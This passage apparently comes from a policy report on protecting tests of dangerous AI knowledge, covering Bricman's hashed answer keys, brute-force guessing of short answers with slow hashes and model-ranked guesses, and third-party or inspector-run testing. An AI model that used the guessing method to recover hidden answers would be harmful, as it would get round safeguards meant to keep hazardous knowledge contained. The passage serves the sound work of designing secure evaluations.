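All these measures limit what vendors can see, but a developer that runs a test on its own servers sees the questions and, if it also does the scoring, normally the answers. Hashing lets the developer score the test without seeing the answers. A hash function turns a text into a string of characters. The same text always produces the same string, but there is no practical way to run the function backwards. Websites store passwords this way so that they can check them without keeping readable copies.

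Bricman (2023), in *Hashmarks*, applied the idea to tests of dangerous knowledge. The procedure has four steps:

1. Each expert writes questions and answers, hashes each answer together with its question, and sends the questions and hashes to an auditor.
2. The auditor sends each expert the other experts' questions, without their hashes. The experts answer the ones they feel sure about, hash those answers in the same way and send them back.
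3. The auditor drops any question that too few experts answered or on which their hashes disagree. Identical hashes mean identical answers, so the auditor can check for agreement without being able to read a single answer.
4. The auditor publishes the remaining questions and hashes. A developer puts the questions to its model, hashes the replies and counts the matches.

This design is attractive for a test that passes through many vendors because nobody holds a complete answer key. A hacker who stole the auditor's database would get only the questions and hashes.

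The obvious attack is to guess an answer, hash it and see whether it matches the hash of the correct answer. Bricman proposes a deliberately slow hash function, which takes an ordinary processor core about a minute per attempt. Scoring one model on 200 questions would then take a tolerable three hours and twenty minutes or so on a single core. Hashing each answer with its question also prevents an attacker from computing one table of hashes and using it on the whole test.

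Slow hashing doesn't protect short answers. If a question asks for the best temperature for rising dough in whole degrees between 0 and 50, there are only 51 possibilities, and one core can try them all in under an hour. If the answer is one of 10,000 known ingredients, the search takes one core about a week or 100 cores less than two hours, and costs about $8 either way at five cents per core-hour. An attacker can speed this up by having a language model list the most likely answers first. Bricman replies that a model that finds the answer within 100 attempts arguably has some of the knowledge already, but the search also shows the attacker which guess is right, and for a beginner that confirmation may be the most valuable part.

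Long answers are hard to guess, but they can't be scored by comparing hashes because any change in wording produces a completely different hash. "Under-fermented" and "underfermented" would not match, and two bakers are unlikely to explain a gummy loaf in exactly the same words. The method works only for answers that have one exact wording and are hard to guess, such as the standard name of a little-known chemical, so it suits tests of factual recall rather than open-ended problems.

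Bricman also acknowledges that a developer can lie about its score. Cryptographic proofs might one day show that a particular model produced a particular result, but they were at an early stage when Bricman wrote. For now, a hashed test is much more useful to a developer that wants to know what its model can do than to a regulator checking up on a reluctant developer.

The most serious objection is that the questions remain readable, so the attention hazard described earlier remains. Seeing that an answer has been hidden may even tempt people to look for it. Bricman suggests mixing the sensitive questions with many harmless ones. But if only 20 of 200 questions matter, a model could score 90% while missing all 20, or 10% by getting only those 20 right. Officials could avoid this problem by asking the developer which questions its model answered correctly, then privately counting the ones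 that matter. Some questions, though, would be too revealing to publish however many decoys surrounded them. On the scale used earlier, hashing moves a full test from grade 4 to grade 3 at best, so the developer should receive the questions privately.

### A trusted third party

In another design, the government gives the test to an independent body, and the developer gives that body a copy of its model. The body runs the test on its own secure computers, reports the score and deletes everything. This keeps the questions from the developer and the model from the government. Unlike hashing, it works with open-ended questions, because the independent body has the full scoring guide.

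The arrangement requires the government and the developer to trust a third party instead of each other. The government has to trust the third party to keep the items and transcripts secret, report the score honestly and know how to get an unfamiliar model to perform at its best. The developer has to trust it not to copy the weights, which may be worth billions of dollars. Both have to trust its staff, its computers and its promise to delete the material. The third party can show that a disk is blank but can't prove that nobody copied the data before it was erased. The government also needs some assurance that the model tested is the one the developer will release.

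A suitable third party may be hard to find. The AI Office is an awkward candidate because Article 93 of the AI Act lets the Commission ask a developer to restrict a model, and the developer may not want that regulator to hold its weights. A private evaluator may depend on developers for income. The third party also needs enough specialised hardware to run the largest models, and developers often run theirs on custom systems that are difficult to reproduce.

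The model could instead stay in the developer's data centre while an inspector brings in the test, watches it run and supervises the deletion of the logs. That avoids moving the weights, but it shifts some of the risk back to the government:

| Where the test runs | Whom the government must trust | Whom the developer must trust |
|---|---|---|
| On the third party's computers | The third party, with the items, transcripts and score; the developer, to supply the real model | The third party, with the weights |
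| In the developer's data centre, with an inspector | The developer's administrators, not to read the items; the inspector, to notice if they do | The inspector, with what they learn about its systems |
| On the developer's computers, with a hashed key | The developer, with the questions and the score | Nobody, as far as the weights are concerned |

Secure enclaves, which are protected areas of a computer, could reduce the trust required in the first two arrangements by hiding the test from the computer's own administrators. Charnock and colleagues note that enclaves still need all parties to be online at the same time, and that privacy-preserving tools in general must probably become more efficient before anyone can rely on them for very large computations.

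Sending an inspector to the data centre seems most practical for a small grade 4 set, since a developer is more likely to admit a visitor than to hand over its weights. The government and the developer should agree beforehand on what happens to the transcripts. If the inspector deletes them all, nobody can check the scoring later, but leaving them with the developer would reveal the test. The inspector could take an encrypted copy back to a government system and erase all other copies, though the government would then have another grade 4 file to protect.
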